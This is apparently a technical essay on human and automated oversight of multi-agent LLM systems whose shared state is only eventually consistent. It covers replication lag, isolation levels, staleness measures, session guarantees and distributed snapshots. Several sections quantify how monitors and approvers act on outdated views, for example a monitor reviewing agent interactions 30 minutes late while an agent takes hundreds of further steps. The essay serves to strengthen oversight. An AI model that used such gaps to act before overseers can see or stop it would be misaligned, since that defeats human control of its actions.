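# Overseeing multi-agent AI systems whose shared state is only eventually consistent

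## Shared state, copies and the overseer who reads them

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work at the same time on one job or on overlapping jobs. Each agent is a large language model running in a loop. The model writes a tool call, such as a request to read a file or run a command. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model as input for its next step. The agent can see or change things outside its own conversation only through tool calls. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the coding products that now run several agents in parallel, and also mentions Kimi Agent Swarm, which puts up to a hundred agents on a single job.

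The agents are connected by their shared state, which is the data that several of them read and change. It may be a folder of files, a database, a shared document or the configuration of a Kubernetes cluster (Kubernetes is software for running programs across many machines). *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) models this as a set of agents, a shared memory whose cells hold values, and a registry of tools. Every operation in the model has a generation phase, in which the agent works out what it will write. That phase is slow, and the other agents go on writing in the meantime. Lyu and colleagues put an agent's transaction at seconds to minutes, while a database transaction typically takes milliseconds.

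An overseer is a person or program that reads the shared state to approve, correct or stop what the agents do. The overseer usually reads one of several copies, which agree with one another only after a delay. The overseer bases a decision on that copy, but the state may have changed by the time the decision takes effect.

### What eventual consistency promises

Systems keep replicas, or copies of the same data, so that the data survives the loss of a machine or so that readers get faster answers. A change arrives at one replica and then travels to the others. Werner Vogels (2007), in *Eventually Consistent*, gave the definition of eventual consistency that most engineers use, which is that if an item receives no more updates, every read of it will eventually return the last value written. The time this takes is called the "inconsistency window". In the published version of the article, Vogels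 adds that the window's maximum size can be calculated if no failures occur, but he gives no maximum for when they do.

The formal version makes the missing time limit easy to see. Viotti and Vukolić (2015), in *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems*, take all the reads and writes in a run and define two relations on them. Write $a \xrightarrow{rb} b$ if operation $a$ returned before $b$ began, and $a \xrightarrow{vis} b$ if the effects of $a$ are visible to $b$. A session $f$ is everything that one process does. The central condition is that for every operation $a$ and every session $f$,

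$$|\{\, b \in f : a \xrightarrow{rb} b \ \wedge\ \neg(a \xrightarrow{vis} b) \,\}| < \infty .$$

Under eventual consistency, each reader may miss a given write any finite number of times, even a million. Two further conditions rule out circular causation and require each read to return a value that follows from the writes visible to it, but neither refers to real time. Eventual consistency sets no time limit on when a write must become visible, unlike the family of bounded-staleness guarantees defined in the same survey, under which any operation that begins at least $\Delta$ seconds after a write has returned must see that write.

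*Safety and Liveness* (Bailis, 2012) describes eventual consistency using the standard distinction between liveness properties, which guarantee that something good eventually happens, and safety properties, which guarantee that nothing bad happens. Eventual consistency by itself is only a liveness property, so a store that returns 42 for every read satisfies it, even if nobody ever wrote 42. Deployed databases such as Riak, Cassandra and DynamoDB return only values that someone wrote, and often use timestamps to decide which one to keep. But no vendor can guarantee that replicas will agree within a fixed number of seconds in all circumstances, because a network failure that separates them can outlast any limit the vendor picks.

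The phrase "after updates cease" may also be a problem for agents. A team may write to the same item every few seconds, so under Vogels's wording the guarantee of consistency may never apply while the team is working, which is when somebody needs to oversee it.

### Where agent systems keep copies

The simplest case is a database with a standby. In PostgreSQL, an open-source database, a primary server accepts changes and a standby server replays them and answers read-only queries. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* warns that the same query, run on both at nearly the same time, can return different results, and it calls the standby's data eventually consistent with the primary's. The delay is usually short. Huawei Cloud's *What Is the Time Delay for Primary/Standby Replication?* puts it at a few seconds when the primary is under heavy load. But a long query on the standby may hold up incoming changes,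 and the administrator can set the limit on this to "wait forever". An auditor who runs a big report on the standby can therefore leave everyone else who queries it reading older data.

Kubernetes relies on controllers, programs that compare the cluster's actual state with the desired one and correct the difference. Each controller works from a cache, a local copy of the state that is updated through a stream of change notices. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-5647*, a design proposal, that stream is eventually consistent, and at large scale controllers fall behind and act on outdated information. Kubernetes' *Staleness Mitigation and Observability for Controllers* (2026) describes an April 2026 release that lets four of the controllers check how current their cache is before they act. Controllers do an overseer's job without a human, in that they read a delayed copy, decide what to do, and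 act on the original.

A search index is a copy, though people seldom think of it as one. When an agent searches a company's documents, it often queries an index that a background job builds from them. Until the job runs again, the search returns old text and misses new files.

A code branch doesn't receive changes from other branches until someone merges them. Programmers often give each coding agent its own working copy of the repository, so the copies stay out of sync for as long as the task lasts. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports a case in which two Claude Code agents in separate working copies each created a database migration (a script that changes a database's structure) numbered 267. The two scripts had the same filename but defined different structures, and the later one silently overwrote the earlier.

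The last kind of copy, a language model's context window, is peculiar to AI agents. It is the text the model takes as input at each step, and the software around the model appends every tool result to it. If an agent reads item $x$ and gets the value $v_0$, then $v_0$ stays in the context and the model keeps reasoning from it, even after another agent has changed $x$ to $v_1$. Lyu and colleagues call the sum of these readings the agent's view, and point out that it catches up only if the runtime makes the agent read again or notifies it of the change. This makes the context window worse than an ordinary replica such as a lagging standby, which converges if one waits. By default, the context is not even eventually consistent, because waiting does not update an old reading.

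Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define the condition precisely. An observation $o_i$, made by reading resource $R$ at step $i$, is stale at step $j$ if it is still in the context and

$$o_i \neq \mathrm{read}_j(R).$$

In one example, an agent reads a shop's configuration file, which sets the free shipping threshold at 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no.

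They then measured how strongly models rely on such readings. They took 40 questions that require facts from several documents, altered a supporting fact in the files, let the agent read the altered version, and immediately restored the original, so that the files held the correct answer while the agent's context still held the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of the 40 correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 24. With no alteration, all three got all 40. An alert that a file had changed raised the scores only to 26, 23 and 31, because the models did not always act on it. In the GLM runs, the model answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file after an alert. Concord, the repair system Liu and colleagues built, replaces or removes the outdated text itself, and with it every model scored 40.

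The test forces a change at the worst possible instant in every task and gives the agents only a few tools, so we can learn little from it about how often such changes happen in ordinary work. It does suggest that when one happens, a model that isn't prompted to look again will quite often fail to do so. Concord also doesn't update any summary or plan that the agent has already drawn from the old reading, and these are copies too, one step further from the shared state.

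### The overseer as one more reader

An overseer reads, decides and acts like any other client of a data store, and differs mostly in its circumstances. A human overseer takes much longer to make a decision than a database takes to complete a write. Overseers also get information from outside the store, by chat message or telephone. Their view of the store is often a copy of a copy, because the screen shows data from a replica and the person remembers what the screen showed a minute ago. An overseer that is itself a language model has a context window, with all the defects described above.

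Suppose four purchasing agents, A, B, C and D, buy equipment for a company from a common budget. They share a ledger that lists every request, approval and order, along with the remaining balance. The company keeps two copies of the ledger, a primary and a standby. The agents read and write the primary. The standby receives each change 5 seconds later, and the overseer's screen shows the standby. Agents may place orders below $2,000 on their own, but anything larger needs the overseer's approval. The overseer can only approve a purchase or stop an agent, and each action adds an entry to the primary. Once an agent has an approval, it places the order without checking the balance again.

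Suppose $4,000 is left, and A wants to buy laptops for $3,000.

| Time | Event | Balance in the primary | Balance on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A enters a request for the laptops | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 10:00:05 | The request appears on the screen | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 10:00:22 | B orders cables for $800 | $3,200 | $4,000 |
| 10:00:25 | The overseer approves the laptops | $3,200 | $4,000 |
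| 10:00:26 | A reads the approval and places the order | $200 | $4,000 |
| 10:00:27 | B's order appears on the screen | $200 | $3,200 |
| 10:00:30 | The approval appears on the screen | $200 | $3,200 |
| 10:00:31 | A's order appears on the screen | $200 | $200 |

This purchase stayed within budget partly by luck. The overseer weighed $3,000 against a balance of $4,000 that was already three seconds out of date. If B had spent $1,500 on cables, the same click would have overdrawn the budget by $500. A faster standby would not remove the risk entirely. An overseer who read the balance at 10:00:05 and studied the laptop specifications for the next twenty seconds would still have had $4,000 in mind at 10:00:25.

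### From eventual to linearizable

Data stores can guarantee more than eventual agreement. *A Unified, Practical, and Understandable Model of Non-transactional Consistency Levels* (Hu, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2024) organizes these guarantees by the orders of events that each one permits.

Under eventual consistency, a store may show changes in any order before its copies agree, so a screen could show A's order for the laptops before the approval that allowed it. Causal consistency prevents this because a reader who sees an effect also sees its causes. Readers also always see their own writes. Plain causal consistency lets two readers disagree forever about causally unrelated writes, so practical systems add convergence, which gives causal+ consistency. Sequential consistency gives all readers one order of events, which keeps each client's operations in the order the client issued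 them but may lag behind real time. Linearizability removes this lag, so any read that begins after a write has completed returns that write or a later one, as if there were only one copy.

The ledger does not exactly match any one of these levels. A PostgreSQL standby applies the primary's changes in order, so the screen shows a real past state of the ledger, 5 seconds old. But the overseer writes to the primary and reads from the standby. Anyone who approves the laptops at 10:00:25 and looks again at 10:00:27 will not find the approval, which breaks the causal rule that users see their own writes and may lead them to click again.

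The difference between sequential consistency and linearizability matters more to overseers than to most readers because overseers also receive messages outside the store. Suppose A finishes its order and tells the overseer so in a chat window, but the overseer then looks at the ledger and finds no order. A sequentially consistent store allows this, as Hu and colleagues explain, because the message bypassed the store, which has no record that the order came before the overseer's read. Of the four levels, only linearizability rules this out. But by the CAP theorem, a store can't be both linearizable and available when a network failure cuts its replicas off from one another.

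### Consistency is not isolation

The four consistency levels concern single reads and writes. An agent's task usually needs several steps, such as reading the balance, comparing prices and entering an order. Databases let a program group such steps into a transaction. Isolation is the degree to which the database protects a transaction from interference by other transactions running at the same time.

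PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* describes the three levels that matter here. Under read committed, the default, each query sees only the work that other transactions had committed when the query began, so two queries in one transaction can return different balances for the same account. Under snapshot isolation, the whole transaction reads from a single snapshot, and the database cancels the transaction if it tries to change a row that another transaction has changed since the snapshot was taken. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defined snapshot isolation and showed that it is weaker than serializability, the strictest of the three, under which concurrent transactions produce the same result as if they had run one at a time in some order.

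Snapshot isolation allows errors that are easy to miss. Suppose the values of class 1 in a table sum to 30 and those of class 2 sum to 300. One transaction adds up class 1 and inserts the total as a new row in class 2, while another adds up class 2 and inserts the total as a new row in class 1. Under snapshot isolation both succeed, with totals of 30 and 300. If they had run one after the other, the second would have counted the first's new row and got 330. The names of isolation settings can also mislead. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* reports that PostgreSQL users who asked for "serializable" once received snapshot isolation, and that Oracle users still did when the paper appeared in 2012.

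Lyu and colleagues apply the serializable standard to whole runs of agents. A team's work is correct if running the agents one at a time, in some order, would have given each agent the same readings and left the same final state. Common agent frameworks do not provide this. *S-Bus* (2026) notes that LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI pass shared state along in three different ways, and that none has rules about which agent owns the right to write an item. The theory is also recent. In March 2026, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) stated that nobody had formally defined consistency for multi-agent memory. Three months later, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) credited Khan with the first formal hierarchy. Khan says the model behind it does not directly mirror any single deployed system.

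Even specialists confuse consistency with isolation. Daniel Abadi's *Demystifying Database Systems, Part 4* (Fauna, 2019) separates them with two counterexamples. In the first, a perfectly consistent store produces a wrong result. The same can happen in the ledger, even if it is linearizable. C and D both read a balance of $4,000. C spends $500 and writes $3,500, then D spends $700 and writes $3,300. Each read returned the latest completed write, but the ledger now overstates the balance by $500. Fresher copies would not have prevented the error, because it arose between the reads and the writes.

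The second counterexample is a store that isolates transactions perfectly but returns useless answers. Serializability requires only that the results be consistent with some one-at-a-time order of transactions, and that order need not match real time. A serializable database could therefore return an empty result for every read-only query, as though each had run before the first write. Most of what an overseer does is read-only, so under serializability alone the purchasing overseer's screen could stay blank all day. Strict serializability prevents this by also requiring the order to match real time, as linearizability does.

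## How old a view is when the overseer acts

When the overseer approved the laptops, the view on the screen was 5 seconds old and had missed one change, B's order for cables. Age and the number of missed changes both measure staleness, but an older view hasn't always missed more changes. An hour-old view of a balance is still correct if the balance hasn't changed, while a view half a second old may have missed several orders.

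### Three measures of staleness

In network engineering, "age of information" means the time since the moment a view describes. It grows by one second every second until an update arrives. *Version Age of Information in Clustered Gossip Networks* (2021) points out that this measure treats a reader as out of date even when the source has not changed and the reader has the latest information.

Version age avoids this. Number the successive values of an item 1, 2, 3 and so on. If $N_s(t)$ is the number of the item's current value at time $t$ and $N_v(t)$ is the number of the value in the view, the version age is

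$$X(t) = N_s(t) - N_v(t),$$

which stays at zero until someone changes the item. According to *Age of Information in Gossip Networks* (2023), version age suits things that change at separate, random moments, and ordinary age suits things that vary continuously, such as a temperature. A bank balance is the first sort of thing. But version age gives a $5 order for pens the same weight as a $3,000 order for laptops. The survey *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025) lets a new version mean any significant change, so the company could count only changes above, say, $500.

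An overseer who may have to stop an agent also needs to know how many actions the agents have taken since the moment the view describes. Some actions leave no trace in the shared state. If C emailed a supplier at 10:00:23, the email did not change the balance's version age. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studies automated systems that act at a steady pace. It converts a delay from seconds into steps by dividing it by the time between steps and rounding up. In a system that acts every quarter of a second, a 2-second delay is 8 steps. The paper measures the delay from when the system observes its surroundings, rather than from the checker's verdict, because the surroundings keep changing while the checker works.

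### Where the time goes

The laptop example counted only the standby's lag. Suppose that a logging program now collects entries from the standby and the screen refreshes from that log, which adds 10 seconds. The overseer then takes 45 seconds to decide, and the order takes 2 seconds to reach the agent. The age of the view when the order takes effect is

$$\underbrace{5}_{\text{replication}} + \underbrace{10}_{\text{log and display}} + \underbrace{45}_{\text{deciding}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{delivery}} = 62 \text{ seconds}.$$

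The 45 seconds is an assumption, though not a generous one. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes 238 words a minute as the average adult's silent reading speed. At that speed, a person can read about 180 words in 45 seconds.

Suppose also that other departments share the ledger, which receives 3 writes a second. By the time the order arrives, the overseer has missed 186 writes. The four purchasing agents could hardly produce that many by themselves. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which describes a guard model that checks each of an agent's tool calls, timed an agent running on GPT-5.5 at 3.75 seconds per step. At that speed, four agents together take about one step a second, and each takes 16 steps in 62 seconds. Sixteen steps without intervention is a lot by current standards. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems,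 in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. At 3.75 seconds each, ten steps take less time than the overseer's decision.

Most of the 186 writes have nothing to do with the laptops, so the overseer mainly needs to know whether the balance has changed. If it changes at random, once every 100 seconds on average, the number of changes in $t$ seconds follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of no change is

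$$e^{-t/100} = e^{-0.62} \approx 0.54 .$$

The displayed balance is therefore still right 54% of the time when the order takes effect. If the decision depends on three such items that change independently, all three are still as displayed only 16% of the time. To be 95% sure of a single item, the company would have to cut the whole process to about 5 seconds, and the standby's lag alone takes at least that long. The true percentages are probably lower, because agents ask for approvals when they are busy, which is also when they spend money, while the formula assumes that the timing of the overseer's decisions is unrelated to the timing of the changes.

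How much a delay matters depends on the system as well as the length of the delay. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik took actions that controllers had proposed in five simulators, and checked whether each action was acceptable at the time and again eight steps later. The answer changed for 5.3% of the actions in a simulator that assigns computing jobs, and for 48.4% in one that manages a network of small wireless devices. In the wireless simulator, the figure was close to 48% after a single step, so cutting the delay from eight steps to one would have helped very little. In a simulated marketplace that repairs its own software, the figure rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so a faster check would have helped a good deal.

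An operator can work out these ages only if the log records the time of each reading. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) recommends such timestamps for teams of AI agents, partly because agents that agree may be relying on equally old data.

### Probabilistically bounded staleness

Eventual consistency puts no limit on replication lag, but the likely lag can still be calculated. Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues (2012) calculated it in *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums* for stores such as Cassandra, which keep $N$ copies of each item. A write counts as complete once $W$ copies have confirmed it. A read takes the newest value among the first $R$ copies to answer. If $R + W > N$, at least one of those $R$ copies must have the latest completed write. Operators often pick values too small to meet this condition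 because waiting for fewer copies is faster, and a read can then miss the latest write.

Suppose that the store picks the copies at random for every read and write. The chance of missing the latest version is the number of ways to choose $R$ copies that lack it, divided by the number of ways to choose any $R$ copies. To miss all of the last $k$ versions, a read has to be unlucky $k$ times independently, so the chance is

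$$p_k = \left( \frac{\binom{N-W}{R}}{\binom{N}{R}} \right)^{k} .$$

If a store keeps three copies, reads from one and waits for one to confirm each write, a read misses all of the last $k$ versions with probability $(2/3)^k$. That is 67% for the latest version, 44% for the last two, 13% for the last five and under 2% for the last ten. These figures assume that a write never spreads beyond the copy that first confirmed it. Real stores keep sending the write to the other copies, so $(2/3)^k$ is an upper bound.

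A read returns an old value if the copies that answer first receive the read request before they receive the write. Bailis and colleagues simulated this timing, and their predictions matched a real Cassandra cluster to within about 0.3% on average. They then ran the simulation with delay statistics from LinkedIn and Yammer. With three copies, and each read and write waiting for one copy to reply, the results were as follows.

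| Source of the delay statistics | Reads that are current immediately after a write | Wait until 99.9% of reads are current |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, solid-state drives | 97.4% | 1.85 ms |
| LinkedIn, spinning disks | 43.9% | 45.5 ms |
| Yammer | 89.3% | 1,364 ms |

Yammer's long wait comes from a small share of very slow writes. Even the slowest of these stores was usually up to date long before a person could have read the screen. However, the simulations leave out server crashes and network failures, when an overseer might most want a current view.

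### Measured delays

The best count of outdated reads in a live system is more than ten years old. In *Existential Consistency*, Lu, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2015) logged every request to one in a million of the objects in Facebook's social graph for 12 days, then looked for reads whose results a linearizable store could not have returned. They found 3,628 among 937 million reads of vertices (such as users and posts), or about 0.0004%. The rate for edges, the links between vertices, was about 0.0007%.

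Facebook's rates are a poor guide to what a team of agents will see. Lu and colleagues attribute them to two features of Facebook's traffic. Only 1 in 450 operations on vertices was a write, and users mostly read from the same group of servers they wrote to. The "like" edges, which users changed and read frequently, caused about 60% of the anomalies on edges. The purchasing ledger is much more like these edges. With a 5-second lag and a balance that changes every 100 seconds on average, about 4.9% of the overseer's reads return an outdated balance, which is more than ten thousand times Facebook's rate for vertices.

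Replication can be very fast. *Taurus Database* (2024) reports a lag below 11 milliseconds on a cloud database under a stream of writes, though with no queries running on the replica. Search indexes are slower. In a test that added search to an existing application, *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026) found that new entries took an average of 911 milliseconds to enter the index, with a 95th percentile of 1,969 milliseconds. Almost all of this delay came from a program that checked for changes every 2 seconds. One of the 40 test entries entered the index but ranked 12th in a search that returned ten results, so waiting longer would not have made it visible to a reader.

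Delays like these are easy to measure incorrectly. The usual method, which *How to Evaluate Distributed Coordination Systems?* (2024) describes, is to announce each write as soon as it completes and have another client read the item repeatedly until the new value appears. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) first wrote a whole batch of entries before searching for any of them. All of them were searchable by then, so the recorded delay reflected the test program's queue and grew with the number of entries. A direct measurement on a memory service with a single customer's data gave a delay of about 1 second.

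Logs for human review can be delayed far longer than any of these. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends and passes suspicious cases to people. At 3.75 seconds per step, an agent could take another 480 steps in that time. Such a monitor can detect a harmful action but will usually be too late to prevent it.

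### Session guarantees

An overseer can tolerate a view that is a few seconds old more easily than one that contradicts what they have just done or seen. *Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data* (Terry, Demers and colleagues, 1994) defines four guarantees that prevent such contradictions without making every copy current. Each applies to a session, the sequence of reads and writes that one user or program makes.

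Under read-your-writes, every read in a session uses a copy that already has all of that session's earlier writes. Terry and colleagues give the example of Grapevine, an early mail system, whose users sometimes changed their password and then found that the system rejected the new one, because the login program had contacted a server that the change had not yet reached. An overseer without this guarantee stops agent B, looks at the screen, and sees B still running. The overseer can't tell whether the order failed or the screen is behind. They may even shut down the whole team because one agent seems to be ignoring instructions. (Whether B has in fact stopped is a further question, which depends on the copy that B reads.)

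Monotonic reads means that a session never goes back to an older state. Formally, if read $R_1$ comes before read $R_2$, the copy that answers $R_2$ must contain every write that affected the answer to $R_1$. Suppose the company adds a second standby with a lag of 12 seconds, and the screen switches between the two standbys. Without this guarantee, the overseer could see that B has stopped, refresh, and see B running again, as though somebody had restarted it.

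Refreshing more often can make an overseer more likely to see an older version of an item than the one they saw last. In Bailis and colleagues' model, with three copies of the data and each read and each write using one copy, the chance of this is at most $(2/3)^{1+w/r}$, where $w$ is how often anyone writes the item and $r$ is how often this reader reads it. The limit rises with more frequent reads because fewer new versions arrive between them. For an item that changes once a second, it is 1.2% for an overseer who looks every ten seconds and 44% for one who looks every second.

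The other two guarantees concern the order in which writes reach the copies. Under writes-follow-reads, nobody sees the overseer's rejection of a request before the request itself. Monotonic writes keeps the overseer's own orders in sequence, so a "restart B" sent after "stop B" cannot arrive first and leave B stopped.

These guarantees add fairly little overhead. Shi, Pruett and colleagues, in *Consistency across Read-Optimized Online Stores at Facebook*, describe FlightTracker, which gives users read-your-writes on top of an eventually consistent store. But the guarantees may not hold during a network failure. *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees* explains that a store can keep reads monotonic even when its servers can't communicate, by returning only the writes that every server already has, though this makes the view older. Read-your-writes is not possible if every working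 server must answer during such a failure, because an overseer cut off from the server that took the stop order may reach only servers that have never received it. In Terry and colleagues' design, the store can report that it can't meet a guarantee, and a screen that showed "your last order is not visible here yet" would prevent much of the confusion.

An overseer who stops B on a phone and then checks on a laptop also needs both devices to belong to the same session. Even together, the four guarantees don't limit how out of date the overseer's view of the agents' own writes can be, so a screen can meet all four while showing what the agents were doing an hour ago.

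### The limits of a fresh read

A linearizable ledger always returns the latest balance, so using one would remove the standby's 5 seconds of lag. If the screen also queried the ledger directly, the 10 seconds of log and display lag would go too. The overseer's view would still be 47 seconds old when they act, and they would miss 141 writes. The balance would still be as displayed 63% of the time, instead of 54%. Keeping both lags but halving the deciding time would raise this slightly more, to 67%.

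A linearizable read returns a value that was correct at some instant between the request and the response. Another agent may change the balance before the response reaches the screen, and the read is still linearizable. More time then passes while the overseer reads the value.

Linearizability helps a program that decides quickly. If a program takes 0.1 seconds to decide and its order arrives 0.1 seconds later, the standby's lag makes up nearly all of the view's age. A linearizable read would return the latest balance, which has about a 99.8% chance of still being correct when the order arrives, compared with about 95% for the standby's balance.

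One could also stop the state from changing while the overseer thinks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that runtime approval is the only kind of human check that pauses the agent. But it pauses only the agent that asked. While A waits for an answer about the laptops, B, C and D can keep spending from the same budget. Pausing them too would make the whole team wait for every approval.

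The overseer can also act on an old view if whoever carries out its decision first checks that decision against the current state. The job scheduler in *Laminar* (2026) works this way. Each machine rejected assignments that no longer fitted, so 99% of jobs still started within about 10.5 milliseconds even when the scheduler's information was delayed by up to 100 milliseconds. The purchasing agents don't check decisions against the current state before carrying them out.

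If the overseer is a language model, it also has to use a fresh read instead of the old one. When Liu and colleagues blocked Claude Sonnet 5 from answering until it had looked at an up-to-date list of changes, it got 36 of the 40 questions right, up from 20, but took 7.1 steps per question instead of 4.4. Every extra step gives the other agents more time to change something.

### Deciding time and supervision load

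Automated overseers vary widely in speed. The guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* takes 1.57 seconds to review a step. The AI reviewer in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) investigates business accounts that may have been hijacked. It took 175 seconds on average over 330 reviews, and most of that time was spent waiting for tool calls that ran one after another. The table applies each of these times to the purchasing example, with the other three delays unchanged.

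| Overseer | Deciding time | Age when the order takes effect | Writes missed | Chance that the balance is as displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 s | 19 s | 56 | 83% |
| Person in the example | 45 s | 62 s | 186 | 54% |
| Reviewer in *Business Compromise Detection* | 175 s | 192 s | 576 | 15% |

Replacing the person with a program doesn't guarantee that the overseer acts on a more recent view. A program that investigates thoroughly may act on an older view than a person who glances at the screen.

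*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that firms record how long approvals take, how long people take to acknowledge an alert, and what agents do in the meantime. Published results of this kind for teams of AI agents are hard to find, so the 45 seconds remains a guess, and it could easily be too low. Long and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that a single task generates roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words, which would take more than 13 minutes to read in full. They also cite measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5. Someone trying to read everything that three such agents write would fall behind by at least 18 seconds of reading for every second the agents spend writing.

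Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers experienced in running coding agents in parallel. Most ran two to four sessions at once, and none had directly watched more than eight, though one had handed small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The researchers then had 16 developers do coding tasks with and without a tool that plans the work and shows every agent's status on one screen. With the tool, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the developers finished 63% more tasks per minute. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent. The tasks were short, and these figures count the agents people ran, which may be more than they could oversee well.

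There is also a simple limit from arithmetic. An overseer who needs 45 seconds per request can handle at most 80 an hour, and delays build up well before that point. If requests arrive at random and each takes exactly $s$ seconds, the average wait before the overseer gets to one is

$$\frac{\rho s}{2(1-\rho)},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the time that the overseer is busy. Suppose each agent asks for approval once every ten minutes. With six agents, a request waits 18 seconds on average. With twelve, it waits more than 200. The overseer can still look up the latest balance on reaching a request, but the supplier's price and the agent's reasons for the purchase have been getting older in the queue. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect from such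 systems.

Telling the overseer to hurry would shorten both the wait and the deciding time, but would probably lead to worse decisions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews can get worse when requests are frequent or people are under time pressure. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats the reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every request draws on. These results come from a model, and Turan presents them as a reason to run a study with people. Reviewers make mistakes even when their information is current. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them.

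The obvious experiment is to show people the state of an agent team at various delays and count their wrong approvals and missed stops, but such a study is hard to find. The figures from *Approved Too Late* come from simulators with no human overseers, so they measure how often a delay changes the right decision, but not whether a person who knew about the delay would have allowed for it.

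## Combined views that match no real moment

Even an out-of-date standby shows a state that the ledger was once in. But an overseer's screen often combines several sources, such as a status report from each agent, and the combination may match no real moment. Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, write the state of a whole agent system at time $t$ as a single value, $\mathbf{x}^t$, which covers task progress, shared results and the availability of agents. A monitor can't read this value all at once, because it has to collect the parts one after another while the agents keep working.

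### One permission, two holders or none

Suppose the company allows only one purchasing agent at a time to pay suppliers. That agent holds a payment permission, which it can pass to another agent in a message. Each agent keeps its own record of whether it holds the permission, and the overseer's screen reads these records one by one. Agent A sends the permission to agent B at 11:00:03, and B receives it at 11:00:05.

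| First reading | Second reading | Holders on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| A at 11:00:01: holds it | B at 11:00:06: holds it | Two |
| B at 11:00:01: does not hold it | A at 11:00:06: does not hold it | None |

All four readings are correct. An overseer who sees two holders may stop B for using a permission it shouldn't have. An overseer who sees no holders may issue a new permission, which will create two actual holders.

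The first combination could never have occurred, because B cannot receive the permission before A sends it. The second combination matches the real state at 11:00:04, when the permission was on its way. It misleads the overseer only because the screen leaves out messages in transit.

The example is adapted from *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985), in which two processes pass a single token back and forth. Chandy and Lamport compare the problem to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The scene is too large for one photograph, so several photographers have to piece theirs together, and the birds keep moving in the meantime.

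### Happened-before, vector clocks and consistent cuts

Leslie Lamport's happened-before relation separates the two cases without a shared clock. Event $a$ happened before event $b$, written $a \to b$, if any of these is true:

- The same agent did both, and did $a$ first.
- $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt.
- There is an event $c$ such that $a \to c$ and $c \to b$.

If neither $a \to b$ nor $b \to a$, the two events are concurrent, and the agents' records alone can't show which came first. An entry that one agent writes in the ledger and another reads counts as a message too.

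A cut picks one point in each agent's history and includes everything the agent did up to that point. A cut $C$ is consistent if it never includes an effect without its cause:

$$b \in C \ \wedge\ a \to b \ \Rightarrow\ a \in C .$$

The two-holder screen breaks this condition because it includes B's receipt of the permission but not A's sending of it. The no-holder screen is consistent, since a view can include the sending without the receipt.

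Vector clocks let a program check whether one event happened before another. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent in the team. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the list to each message it sends. An agent that receives a message raises any of its counters that are lower than the message's to match, then adds one to its own. Event $a$ happened before event $b$ exactly when no counter in $a$'s list is higher than in $b$'s and at least one is lower.

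Say that A pays a supplier at 11:00:00 and then sends the permission to B. Leaving out C and D, whose counters stay at zero, A's list is $(1,0)$ after the payment and $(2,0)$ after the sending, and B's list is $(2,1)$ after the receipt. Let $V_i$ be the list in the state that the screen shows for agent $i$. Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, give the test for a consistent combination:

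$$V_i[i] \ge V_j[i] \quad \text{for all } i, j .$$

In other words, no agent's state may depend on an event of agent $i$ that the state shown for $i$ doesn't include. The two-holder screen shows A at $(1,0)$ and B at $(2,1)$. B's state depends on two events of A, but A's state includes only one, so it fails. The no-holder screen shows A at $(2,0)$ and B at $(0,0)$, and it passes.

Vector clocks track only the messages that carry them. If A emails a supplier and the supplier then phones someone who instructs B, the clocks don't record the connection, and a monitor will treat A's email and B's next action as concurrent.

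### The Chandy–Lamport snapshot

A monitor can use vector clocks to reject inconsistent combinations of agents' states. Chandy and Lamport's algorithm produces a consistent combination directly, along with the messages in transit, without stopping the agents. It assumes that every message eventually arrives and that messages between any two agents arrive in the order sent. It uses a message called a marker, which has no effect on the agents' work.

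1. Any agent can start. It records its own state and then sends a marker to every other agent before it sends them anything else.
2. An agent that receives its first marker records its own state, records the channel on which the marker came as empty, and sends markers to all the others in the same way.
3. An agent that has already recorded its state when a marker arrives records the messages that reached it on that channel after it recorded its state and before the marker. Those messages were in transit.

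A team of four has twelve one-way channels, so a snapshot takes twelve markers.

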